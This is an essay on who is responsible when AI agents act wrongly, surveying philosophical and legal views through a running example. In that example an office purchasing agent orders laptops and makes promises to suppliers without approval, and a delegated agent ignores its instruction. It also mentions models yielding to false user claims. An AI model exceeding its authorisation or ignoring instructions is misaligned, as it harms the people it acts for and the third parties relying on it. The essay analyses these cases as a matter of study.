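If supplier A wins its claim, the office has to pay for laptops that its agent ordered without approval. That settles who loses the money, but not who was at fault. "Responsible" can mean that someone caused an outcome, owes an explanation for it, deserves blame for it or has to pay for it. A toddler who breaks a vase caused the damage, but nobody can fairly blame him or bill him for it. A company may have to pay for an accident that its driver caused, even if it trained and supervised him well.

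Writers on AI don't all mean the same thing by "responsible". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some ask whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while others ask who must explain and justify what happened. These questions have different answers for the laptop agent.

| Meaning | Does it apply to the agent that wrote "Agreed"? |
|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Yes, because A would have had no order without that message |
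| Owing an explanation | Doubtful. The agent can produce records and reasons, but A will want an explanation from the office |
| Deserving blame | Philosophers disagree |
| Having to pay | No, because the agent owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person |

### Matthias's responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility hold a person responsible only if she had some control over the outcome, could have known what her action might lead to, and acted freely. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who had enough control or knowledge to meet these conditions.

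With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If she runs it as the manual describes, she controls it and answers for the results. If it does something else because of a defect, the manufacturer answers. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it.
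2. A machine that learns on the job changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

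The second step only partly fits language-model agents. The laptop agent's underlying model normally stays the same while the agent works, so it doesn't learn as the lift does. But Matthias also argued that nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, and that some of the control a programmer loses over a machine passes to its surroundings. Both points apply to an agent whose next action may depend on an e-mail from a stranger.

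### Answering for the risk

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer replied that everyday ideas of responsibility can deal with such cases. Someone who deploys a machine knowing that it may behave unpredictably can be held responsible for taking that risk. Suppose the finance manager knows that her agent makes an unauthorised promise in one negotiation out of 500, and she has it conduct 1,000 a year. She cannot tell which negotiations will go wrong, but she should expect about two unauthorised promises a year.

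Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because knowing how often a machine fails doesn't guarantee that it won't fail this time. That seems hasty, since we blame a driver for looking at her phone even though she doesn't know whether she will hit anyone. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling lifts without warning buyers of the dangers.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the risk was reasonable to take. If the office tested its agent, limited its access and checked its messages, the manager may have done nothing wrong, and D could still lose $2,000 because of a promise the agent made. It would be unfair to blame her for the loss just because it was large. But someone can compensate D even if nobody is to blame. Matthias says society already shares the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance.

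Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's action to people, we can hold them responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then there is nobody to hold responsible and it is a mistake to demand that someone be. Tigard adds that it may make sense to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

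The second half of the dilemma would not satisfy supplier D. If lightning burned down its warehouse, D would have no one to blame and wouldn't feel that a culprit was missing. A promise the agent sends in the office's name is different because someone chose to put the agent there. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* suggests demanding answers as a practical way forward. D can ask the office why its agent was able to make the promise, and the answer may show who could have prevented it.

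*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people often act without full knowledge or control, and that we hold them responsible anyway. But it objects that he doesn't explain what justifies these practices. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it argues that they are justified because holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. If the manager reprimands a new clerk for promising too much, the clerk will probably be more careful next time. Reprimanding the laptop agent may change its next reply, but won't affect later conversations unless someone stores the correction or retrains the model.

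### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate acting wrongly from being responsible for it. A system is an agent, on their account, if it has three properties:

- It is *interactive*, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is *autonomous*, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- It is *adaptable*, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

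Whether a system has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. An engineer who knows that the model's parameters are fixed might say that the laptop agent never changes its rules. A supplier who sees only its messages would notice that it stopped offering deposits after a bad experience and would call it adaptable.

The observer judges such an agent by setting a threshold on its actions, such as "no order above $10,000 without approval". The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. It doesn't need free will, feelings or mental states to be judged this way. Floridi and Sanders would respond to a bad agent by modifying, isolating or deleting it, which doesn't require anyone to resent it.

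This is a sensible way to deal with faulty software, but it strips moral words of much of their usual meaning. An agent that breaks the limit once in 10,000 orders is as evil by this definition as one that breaks it every day. Calling the agent accountable also doesn't give D an explanation or any money, so people still have to provide both.

### The comparison with corporations

Many people already blame things that are not human beings. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which many philosophers would call culpable for giving patients contaminated blood products. Individual employees may bear only part of the blame.

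Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can make decisions that don't simply reflect its members' views. Suppose three managers will buy from a supplier only if it is both safe and cheap, and they vote on each point separately.

| | Is it safe? | Is it cheap? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
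| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a group of three managers follows its majority views on safety and price, it can decide to make a purchase that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that List has since argued that we might treat some AI systems like such groups. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

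Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that companies are the wrong model, because the arguments for holding them responsible don't carry over to AI agents. One difference is that a company, unlike the laptop agent, contains people who would mind a fine. Its shareholders would lose money and might replace the managers.

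Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot be accountable because they are not sentient. She thinks a system without feelings cannot have the moral understanding that responsibility requires. A company as a whole may not feel anything either, but its members do. Her objection would therefore count against List's comparison without excusing companies.

### Holding a norm under pressure

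Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be accountable if it holds the relevant norms strongly enough, an approach meant to avoid the question of what a machine feels or believes. His term for holding a norm is "normative commitment", but "holding a norm" is clearer here because nothing is owed to another party. Someone who holds a norm may break it, but she is ready to criticise herself or accept criticism, and to try to do better.

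His test for this is *meta-reflection*. A system is *resource-rational* if it does as well as possible given its limits, such as its memory or the information it has. It is meta-reflective if it stays resource-rational when an experimenter changes those limits, even if it has to switch strategies to do so. The conditions under which it fails are the bounds of its capacity. One system holds a norm more strongly than another if its bounds are a proper subset of the other's.

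Suppose we test three purchasing agents on the norm "promise only what the manager has approved".

| Agent | Breaks the norm when |
|---|---|
| X | the correspondence is very long |
| Y | the correspondence is very long, or the supplier insists |
| Z | the deadline is an hour away |

X holds the norm more strongly than Y, because any pressure that makes X stop following it also makes Y stop. Z can't be ranked against either, because it stops following the norm under a different kind of pressure.

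For Fleig-Goldstein, the cause of a failure determines whether the agent is to blame:

| Cause of the failure | Judgement | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A limit the agent could not reasonably improve | Wrong but excusable | The agent relied on a forged approval that nobody could have detected |
| A limit it could have improved | Wrong and blameworthy, but forgivable | It overlooked the instruction once, then corrected its practice |
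| A limit that prevents it from improving enough | Not accountable, because it is incompetent | It apologises every time and makes the same promise again |

An odd consequence is that the worst agents are not to blame at all. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and would exclude these agents from the work rather than punish them.

His account is also unclear about a system that never breaks a rule because it can't. Suppose the ordering software blocks every unapproved order above $10,000. He says that following the rules perfectly in all contexts would amount to unlimited meta-reflection, which would make the block an ideal case of integrity. But he also says that steady performance counts only if the system has to adjust its behavior to maintain it, and the block does the same thing every time. The second view is more plausible, though it means that the block, the safest part of the office's system,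 isn't a candidate for responsibility.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that current language models hold some norms, though their limits differ from ours. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user said so, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. But some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew one, apologised, and drew another. He grants that newer models handle such requests better, but does not concede that today's systems can do without human monitoring.

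| View | What responsibility requires | Whether current systems qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | For wrongdoing without blame, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | An agent with a lasting memory probably does, at a suitable level of abstraction |
| List | Moral judgement, understanding and control | List says only that some systems might |
| Fleig-Goldstein | Holding the relevant norms strongly enough | Partly, but they still need monitoring |
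| Véliz | Sentience | No |

### Making the agent a legal person

The law could make an agent pay even if the agent can't deserve blame. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and appear in court. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that nothing in principle prevents the law from treating artificial agents similarly. Whether it should is a practical question, which depends partly on whether an agent can obey the law, manage money and respond to sanctions. An agent might also be a *dependent* legal person, which has rights and duties but needs someone else to act for it in some matters.

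In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Parliament said in the same resolution that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

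More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. They wrote that a company has people behind it who represent and direct it, whereas an electronic person might not. They also thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. In October 2020, the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Legal personhood would help suppliers only if the agent had money. Suppose the office registers its agent with a fund of $500 and is not liable for anything beyond that. If the agent makes a promise that costs D $2,000, D recovers $500 and loses the other $1,500. If the agent were not a separate legal person, D might have recovered the whole sum from the office. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons in this way to shield themselves from liability.

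A law could require a larger fund or insurance. If one negotiation in 500 causes a $2,000 loss, the insurer has to charge at least $4 per negotiation, which the office will pay. D would benefit from being able to claim without proving which person was at fault. But the legislature could achieve the same thing by requiring the office to buy insurance, without making the agent a legal person.

Sanctions are even harder to design. A fine would come out of money someone else had put in the fund. A court could order the office to delete the agent, but the office could start an identical copy the next morning. To have any effect, the order would have to cover copies and apply to the people who run them, which puts the responsibility back on humans.

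### When a second agent makes the promise

Suppose the laptop agent delegates its talks with D to a negotiating agent from another software company. The negotiating agent writes, "We will buy 40 laptops at $1,170." Nobody at the office wanted this. D turns away another customer and loses $2,000. The views above assign moral responsibility differently, whether or not the promise legally binds the office.

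| View | Who is responsible for the promise |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Anyone who had enough control to prevent it, and otherwise nobody |
| Köhler, Roughley and Sauer | The office, if it knowingly accepted the risk, and perhaps the software company too |
| Tigard | The people to whom D can trace the promise, if there are any |
| Floridi and Sanders | The negotiating agent acted wrongly, but need not be responsible or to blame |
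| List | The negotiating agent, if it meets his conditions, and otherwise the people or organisations behind it |
| Fleig-Goldstein | The negotiating agent, if it is competent and could have avoided the mistake |

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, would look to the humans involved for responsibility. He argues that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated form of agency, but exercise it in collaboration with the humans who start, supervise and manage them. On this view, adding a second artificial agent extends the collaboration but does not remove the humans' role of responsibility.

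The same promise could result from different mistakes. The manager may have forgotten to say that she had to approve the order. She may have said so, but the laptop agent left it out when it delegated the talks. Or the negotiating agent may have received the instruction and ignored it. In all three cases, the office chose to use both agents and can be asked to explain that choice.

An instruction can get lost without anyone making a serious mistake. If each handover loses it 2% of the time, a chain of five handovers loses it almost 10% of the time. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of *many hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed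 interface and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents, so investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

Floridi, in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes that everyone in such a network whose action contributed to the harm is by default fully responsible for it, whether or not they intended it. This gives everyone in the chain a reason to check the others' work. It seems harsh as a rule about blame, since a clerk who only forwarded D's quote would start out fully responsible. It works better as a rule about who has to help explain the harm and prevent it from happening again.

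An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from the people who trained it, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* requires the chain to be traceable. The office could keep it traceable by naming an employee to answer for each agent before that agent delegates anything. That employee would check that the manager's restrictions reached the next agent, and D would know whom to ask if they didn't.
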